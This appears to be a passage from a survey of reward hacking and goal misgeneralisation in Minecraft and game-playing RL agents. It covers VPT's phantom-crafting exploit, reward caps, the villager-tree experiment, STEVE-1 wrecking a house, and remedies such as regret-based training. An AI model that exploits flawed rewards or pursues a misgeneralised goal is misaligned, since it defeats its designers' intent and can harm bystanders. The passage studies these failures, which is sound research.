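Klissarov and colleagues suspected that earlier agents had not found the trick because they explored less. An agent has to survive a fight with a yellow mold, eat it and then stay near other monsters before it can learn that hallucinating leads to reward. Their additional reward made the agent better at exploring, and so more likely to find a flaw that already existed.

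Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how an agent's ability affects its exploitation of flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities, for example by changing network size, training length and how finely the agent could control its actions. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal. In some cases, performance on the real goal improved with ability up to a point, then dropped sharply as the agent switched to a different strategy.

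The VPT agents suggest that an agent needs some ability to find an exploit, but that more ability can also make the intended route more rewarding. The agent that started from random weights couldn't use the menus, so it couldn't have learned phantom crafting. The one that started from the foundation model could use them, and it reportedly found the glitch. The one that started from the early-game model was even better at crafting and reportedly avoided the glitch.

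Which effect is stronger depends on how much reward the exploit earns. A phantom table earns only 1 point and leads to no further reward, so it stops being worthwhile once the agent can make iron tools. The imaginary Oracle earns the full reward for the task, so a better agent would have no reason to give it up unless the real Oracle became easier to reach. Three VPT agents and an incomplete story are too little evidence to establish this as a general rule.

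### Limiting what each item can earn

One defence is to limit how many of an item the agent is rewarded for. The VPT reward covers only eight logs, at 1/8 of a point each, so an agent can get at most 1 point from logs. Without this limit, an agent that only chopped wood, at three seconds a log, could in theory collect 200 logs in a ten-minute game and score 25 points, as much as the best agent averaged.

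The reward has no such limit for diamonds (8/3 points each) or diamond pickaxes (8 points each). This encourages behaviour a player would find pointless, such as making a second and third diamond pickaxe, but the designers chose to reward it.

One drawback of not limiting the diamond reward is that the agent can keep earning points without ever making a pickaxe. If it were rewarded for only three diamonds, the pickaxe would be the only thing left to earn after the third. Instead, it can keep looking for diamonds, and three more are worth as much as a pickaxe. This may be one reason the best agent so rarely turned its diamonds into a pickaxe.

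Unlimited rewards also let an agent gain much more from any bug. If the reward function counted every pick-up, an agent could repeatedly drop a diamond and pick it up again, earning another 8/3 points each time. If phantom crafting worked for diamond pickaxes, an agent with the right ingredients could make one after another for 8 points each and keep its diamonds. There is no sign that this happened. Six phantom pickaxes would have earned 48 points, so an agent that could do this reliably would have averaged far more than 25.

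Limits only control how much reward the agent can gain by repeating something, so they don't help when it gets the wrong thing the first time, as with the phantom table.

### Paying only for a new record

A similarity score such as MineCLIP's needs a different kind of limit, because there are no items to count. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues used one for DECKARD, a Minecraft agent they described in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (2023). DECKARD earns a MineCLIP reward only when its score reaches a new maximum. The score is averaged over 50 steps, it has to exceed 21 to count, and the reward is scaled by 0.005. (These scores are evidently on a larger scale than the cosine between two embeddings, which can't exceed 1.)

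Suppose the record starts at 21 and the agent earns 0.005 times the difference between each new record and the old one.

| Averaged score | Record afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 0 |
| 23 | 23 | 0.010 |
| 26 | 26 | 0.015 |
| 24 | 26 | 0 |
| 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 27 | 27 | 0.005 |

The total is (27 − 21) × 0.005 = 0.030. An agent that found a patch of sky with a score of 27 and stared at it for 500 steps would still get only 0.030. If it got that reward at every step, it would get 15. Looking away and back again doesn't help, because the agent gets nothing for returning to an old score.

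Averaging protects against brief errors. If an odd frame raises the score from 21 to 31 for one step, the 50-step average rises by only 0.2, and the agent earns 0.001 instead of 0.05.

Rewarding the agent only for record scores can't correct a score that ranks the wrong things highest. Suppose the sky scores 27 and a chicken at close range scores 25. An agent that happens to look at the sky long enough sets a record of 27, and after that it gets no reward for walking up to the chicken. It has no reason to keep staring at the sky, but it has also lost the guidance the reward was supposed to provide. The rule works best when MineCLIP's scores roughly track progress and the main danger is that the agent will linger.

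### Staying close to human play

The KL penalty in the VPT experiments, which reduces the agent's reward for moving away from the policy it learned from video, can also discourage exploits. Players rarely stare at the sky for long. An agent that spent its games looking up would incur the penalty at nearly every step, because it would give up things players do all the time, such as walking and looking around. The agent that Jiang and colleagues trained hadn't learned from human play, and it had a small bonus for acting randomly instead of this penalty.

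The KL penalty is a much weaker defence against phantom crafting. The published agent that started from the foundation model was trained with the penalty, so if that was the agent in the story, the penalty didn't prevent the exploit. This is possibly because the exploit consists of actions players take all the time, such as clicking on recipes and closing the inventory. The penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, and closing the menu a fraction of a second early hardly changes them, even though it determines whether the table is real or a phantom.

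The penalty also fades during training, so it holds the agent less and less closely to human play.

A more direct solution to phantom crafting would be to reward what the game records as crafted instead of what appears in the inventory. Better still, the agent could earn the reward for a crafting table when it uses the table to make something, since a phantom can't be used. Either change is simple once someone knows about the glitch. Dharna and colleagues recommend testing a new reward repeatedly and continuing to distrust it afterwards, because undiscovered exploits may remain after the known ones are fixed.

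## When the agent follows the wrong cue or an old habit

The agent wrongly received a point for the phantom crafting table because of a fault in the reward or the game. An agent can learn the wrong thing even when its reward was correct in every training game.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it earned the agent 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dealt with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

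Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent is trained with the correct reward, but in an unfamiliar situation it competently pursues the wrong goal. In their notation, training maximises a reward R, but in the new situation the agent acts as if it were maximising a different reward R′, so it scores badly on R.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which they take to mean that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. If the agent isn't capable of this, its failure is just a loss of skill.

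One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the agent's picture was upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it kept following the partner and losing points. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to contain anything that represents a goal.

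An agent's score helps to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. An agent that hacks its reward scores well while misbehaving, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once if designers write an imperfect reward and the agent then generalises badly from it.

### The villager under the leaves

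Villagers are computer-controlled characters who live in Minecraft villages and trade with players. Image networks often recognise an object by other things that tend to appear with it, so Jucys and colleagues looked for a scene that would fool VPT in this way. They used the agent that OpenAI had trained to make a diamond pickaxe. This agent normally starts a game by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

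The researchers first tried villagers standing under tree leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager in brown clothes, with leaves and some logs above its head. Four invisible barrier blocks held the villager in place and kept the agent from coming closer.

The agent went for this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which took about 20 blows. Jucys and colleagues don't say how many episodes they ran.

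In one recorded episode, the agent ran up to the villager, hit it for a few seconds, then looked up and started hitting the logs. In another, it attacked the villager and then, as it normally does after attacking a tree, opened its inventory, which was empty.

The scene contained real logs, so running towards them was a sensible way to get wood. The agent's mistake was to hit the villager, who was standing where the lowest part of the trunk would usually be.

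The researchers also put two villagers under leaves at equal distances to the agent's left and right. In about 100 runs, the agent went left about as often as right. In several runs it ran past both villagers to some trees further away, and once it turned around and went away. The runs started identically and differed only because the agent's choices are partly random.

### A diamond, a tree and some dropped logs

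Jucys and colleagues also tested the agent in two other situations, though they regard the results as anecdotal. In one, they gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earns about 20 times as much reward as a log, but the agent usually begins a game by chopping trees. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

Two runs are too few to show a preference. More runs wouldn't help much, because an agent that chops one log first can still mine the diamond afterwards, and the delay lowers the diamond's discounted value by only about 6%. A better test would let the agent get only the log or the diamond, for example by removing one as soon as the agent starts on the other.

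In the second situation, the agent started with enough logs for a crafting table, and in most episodes it used them to craft and carried on with the task. On the first try, though, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to find trees to chop. It acted as if it couldn't leave out a step of its routine. The researchers hadn't started recording yet, and they needed more than 500 further episodes to see this behaviour again.

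The agent did this in well under 1% of games. If the researchers had stopped after the first one, they would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about how flexible the agent is. The villager result is much stronger, since a 30% rate is unlikely to be a fluke.

It still lacks a comparison, though. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why one matters. An agent trained in the usual way picked up the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent, used to estimate how often this would happen by accident, did so in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure might suggest that the agent had learned the right goal.

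VPT also hits the air at random while it runs around, so it will land some blows on villagers by accident, but not 20. To show that the leaves matter, though, the researchers would need the rate for a villager held still in the open, which they don't report.

### Looking for the tree inside the network

Jucys and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They switched off its attention outputs one at a time and found that, in the first layer, most of the outputs with the strongest influence on attacking belonged to a single head. Earlier work had singled out the same head, but switching off the whole head had not stopped the agent from completing its tasks.

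A blunter intervention had more effect. The researchers recorded the activity of one early layer while the agent faced a tree, and again while it faced an empty field. They subtracted the second recording from the first, multiplied the difference by three and added the result to the layer's normal activity as the agent played. The agent then kept punching the air where there were no trees. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent didn't punch a tree right in front of it. Adding the difference also destroyed other abilities, so it evidently changed more than the recognition of trees.

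Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, suggest that from a distance VPT responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk. When a real tree and a villager-tree were both in view, slightly more of the highlighting fell on the real one. A picture of one image-processing layer's activity showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, but compressing many signals into three colours could have removed the boundary.

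Saliency maps can mislead too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that learned a shortcut in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height, and the agents had learned to work out where the ball was from that paddle. The maps didn't reveal this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. Researchers found the shortcut only when they hid the opponent or changed how it moved, and the agents played worse.

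### A wrong goal or a mistaken trunk?

Jucys and colleagues write that the agent mistook the villager for a tree, and they classify this as goal misgeneralisation. These are different explanations, because an agent that mistakes a villager for a tree while looking for wood has made a perceptual error but is still pursuing the right goal.

The reward function had no term for villagers, so the agent gained nothing by killing one, and this wasn't reward hacking. The agent lost only time. A creature in Minecraft can normally be hurt only about twice a second, so 20 blows take nearly ten seconds. That delay lowers the discounted value of everything the agent earns afterwards by about 18%. After killing the villager, the agent could still chop the logs and go on to make an iron pickaxe. Langosco and colleagues require a low score for goal misgeneralisation, and the villager paper doesn't report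 the scores, so it's unclear whether this case qualifies.

If the designers care about villagers, the killing is partly a problem with the reward, whatever the agent took the villager for. Even an agent that recognised villagers perfectly would have had no reason to spare one that stood between it and a log, because the reward didn't account for villagers.

The definition from Shah and colleagues fits better. The agent can clearly chop real trees, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal such as "hit the upright brown thing under the leaves". But it is equally consistent with the agent mistaking something else for a trunk. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. In VPT's training, something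 brown and upright under leaves had nearly always been a trunk.

The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when an agent plans with a model of its surroundings but has the wrong goal, a more accurate model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue that goal more competently. VPT doesn't plan like this, but the benefit of better perception also depends on why it makes a mistake. A sharper picture should help if its 128-by-128-pixel view is too coarse to tell a villager from a trunk, but not if the network can already tell them apart and attacks anyway.

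A preliminary test suggests that the network can partly tell a villager from a tree trunk. In front of a real tree, the agent's probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager-tree alone, apparently because it was less certain about the villager than about a real trunk. It still chopped a tree, made a wooden pickaxe and picked up its crafting table. But blocking these attacks also left it stuck when it tried to dig down through grass, so it could no longer complete its task.

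Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- Change one feature at a time (the leaves, the colour of the clothes, the villager itself) over a few hundred runs each, to find out what triggers the attack.
- Give the agent all the wood it needs. If it then leaves the villager-tree alone, it was probably looking for wood. If it still attacks, it is responding to the cue whether or not it needs wood.
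- Train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to distinguish villagers from trunks. If this succeeds, the information is there, though the policy may not use it.
- Penalise the agent for hitting villagers and see how quickly it stops. Very fast learning would suggest that it could already recognise them, which is close to how Shah and colleagues define a capability.

The contrived villager-tree scene can show that the failure exists, but not how often the agent would attack villagers in ordinary play, where they run away. Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained network, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". A second network trained from different random weights might react differently to the same villager.

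They also briefly tried STEVE-1. When told to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses often contain logs, so this may have produced some wood, but a person who asks an agent to chop trees wouldn't want it to destroy a house.

### Training VPT to survive

A team in the Algoverse AI research programme ran three experiments to try to give VPT agents new goals, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. One experiment rewarded exploration and survival, one had an iron sword as its final goal, and one rewarded collecting items.

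The survival experiment started from the agent that makes diamond pickaxes. Agents tend to die at night and restart in daylight, which gives them too little practice in the dark, so the team started 70% of games at night. Converting the rewards into time alive, at 20 steps a second, makes them easier to compare.

| Event | Points | Equivalent time alive |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive for one step | 0.0002 | 0.05 seconds |
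| Entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 | 8.3 minutes |
| Entering a new biome, such as a desert | 100 | 6.9 hours |
| Taking damage | −2 per unit | 8.3 minutes per unit |
| Dying | −300 | 20.8 hours |

A new biome is worth as much as 500,000 steps of staying alive. If the team kept VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the survival points add up to at most

0.0002 / (1 − 0.999) = 0.2,

however long the agent lives. That is a tenth of what it gets for one new area.

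A player who walks in a straight line covers a little over four blocks a second and enters about one new area every second, which earns roughly 500 times as much reward as staying alive. The penalty for dying is large, but a little over two minutes of walking earns it back. The reward therefore encourages the agent to explore without dying.

The team reports that this agent learned to find new areas, to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and to behave differently by day and by night. They say it was clearly better than the original agent at moving through terrain and avoiding monsters, but they describe its play rather than giving survival times or death rates, so it is hard to tell how much longer it survived.

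The team divided the iron sword task into five phases, each with rewards for different materials, and started each phase from the network the previous phase had produced. The agent made no meaningful progress and either kept to its old behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering.

The item experiment gave the agent 1 point for common items such as wood, 5 for less common ones such as coal, and 25 for rare ones. It gave no points for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage. The team wanted to know whether the agent would learn to survive anyway, since it couldn't collect items once it was dead. The agent gathered items well but kept dying from hunger or at night.

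The agent's previous training may explain this. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't have this problem. The diamond pickaxe agent trained on games of 12,000 steps during reinforcement learning. A new Minecraft world normally starts in the morning, and the Algoverse team counts night as beginning at step 13,000, so the agent would rarely have encountered night during this training. The games were also too short for hunger to matter much.

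### Does VPT contain an optimiser with its own goals?

The Algoverse team interprets the iron sword failure as a sign of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. They suggest that VPT acquired its own goals from imitating players, and that these goals overrode the new rewards.

The failure has simpler explanations, the most obvious being too little training. Each phase lasted 10,000 steps with ten games running at once. Even if that means 10,000 steps in each game, the agent played for only 83 minutes per phase, or about seven hours across all five. OpenAI's diamond pickaxe agent trained for over 30,000 times as long.

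The agent may also have had almost nothing to learn from. The method section describes the starting network as the early-game model, which makes fewer than one crafting table an hour on average. In 83 minutes it would probably not make one, and an iron sword requires a table, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and smelted iron. The discussion section instead describes the starting network as a model already trained to make a diamond pickaxe, for which the task should have been much easier. It is therefore unclear how surprising the failure is.

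The rewards had a flaw as well. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points by staying alive for 25 seconds as by dying. If death ended the game, an agent that couldn't earn the item rewards would lose fewer points by dying quickly. The team intended the opposite, and writes that the agent had no incentive to do anything except the current task.

A strong KL penalty could also have held the agent to its old behaviour. The team tried to rule this out by varying the penalty, the learning rate and another setting over several orders of magnitude. This was a reasonable check, but changing the penalty can't help an agent that never receives the reward. Some settings made the agent wander randomly, whereas an optimiser defending its goals would presumably have kept pursuing them. The wandering resembles the damage that large updates did to VPT in OpenAI's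 own experiments.

The team's first experiment is further evidence against the claim. The diamond pickaxe agent did change its behaviour when it could earn points for exploring, and it could earn them almost every second just by walking. The simplest explanation for both results is that the agents learned from frequent rewards but couldn't learn from very rare ones.

VPT might still have internal goals in a broader sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the term "internally-represented goals", which also covers learned representations that play a similar role to an explicit reward model. But habit is enough to explain why an agent keeps doing what it did before, because imitation trains it to repeat what players do and doesn't require search.

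Better evidence for an internal goal would be an agent that found a new way to reach the goal when the usual way was blocked. For example, researchers could remove all the trees, put logs in a chest and check whether the agent looks for them there. Even if it did, it might be acting out of habit, since VPT learned from players who often open chests.

The failure to learn the sword task also isn't goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. This agent did badly on the new reward during training.

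### Changed surroundings in later agents

Later Minecraft studies have varied the surroundings more systematically, though few were designed to find misleading cues. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 3,452 basic tasks and used a language model to vary the landscape, the weather and the player's equipment. In one version of a sheep hunt, the agent has a diamond sword and the sheep is five blocks away, while in another it has a wooden sword and the sheep is eight blocks away. Leading agents did moderately well on simple versions but struggled when the researchers added bad weather or misleading objects.

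When an agent fails a harder version of a task, the reason is unclear, because the agent may simply not be good enough. Delfosse and colleagues avoid this problem by making games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In their main comparison, every type of agent did worse on average on the changed games, most of which were meant to be simpler. The people they tested generally coped well. A similar test in Minecraft might remove all monsters or give every tree the same shape. If an agent did worse, it must have been relying on something the task didn't require.

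*ROCKET-2* takes its goal as a picture, which can come from a different world. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent in a forest received a picture of a player building a bridge in a savanna. It first stacked blocks underneath itself, then began to build horizontally after placing many blocks. In a separate comparison, the agent succeeded 65% of the time on average when it learned by cloning alone, and 94% when it was also trained to predict whether the target was visible and to match it between different views. This comparison did not test the agent with deliberately misleading objects.

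Reinforcement learning can also help an agent cope with new surroundings. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) tested agents trained in Minecraft in other 3D worlds and on a wheeled robot. The pretrained policy did poorly even when the goal image differed only slightly from what it saw. Reinforcement learning improved its success at finding a real ball by up to 41%. But the robot still sometimes hit obstacles and often failed to reach more distant targets, which the researchers attribute to the different look of the real world.

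Another approach separates deciding what should happen from deciding which keys to press. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), one model generates video of the task and another translates it into actions. The researchers tested text instructions in two specially built Minecraft worlds, with ten attempts per instruction. A cloned policy solved some tasks but generalised poorly. The more direct evidence that translating video has an advantage comes from their simulated control tasks outside Minecraft.

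### Making the wrong goal fail in training

The most direct remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to include training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent pursued the coin much more often in the test.

Designers can do this only if they know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find them automatically. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

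G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. It measures how much better the agent could have done. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Regret-based training keeps choosing levels where the current policy's regret is high, and the policy learns to reduce it.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, with scores between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it can stop with this habit in place. Regret-based training would find the one exception, where the mouse may lose nearly a full point, and use mazes like it until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues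 prove that a policy whose worst regret is close to the lowest possible can't fail badly on any mix of the available levels.

In experiments in small grid worlds, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a Minecraft agent that uses a keyboard and mouse.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels. With VPT's reward, an agent that kills a villager loses only a few seconds, so a level with a villager under leaves would produce little regret, and training might never select it. The designers would first have to add a penalty for hurting villagers.
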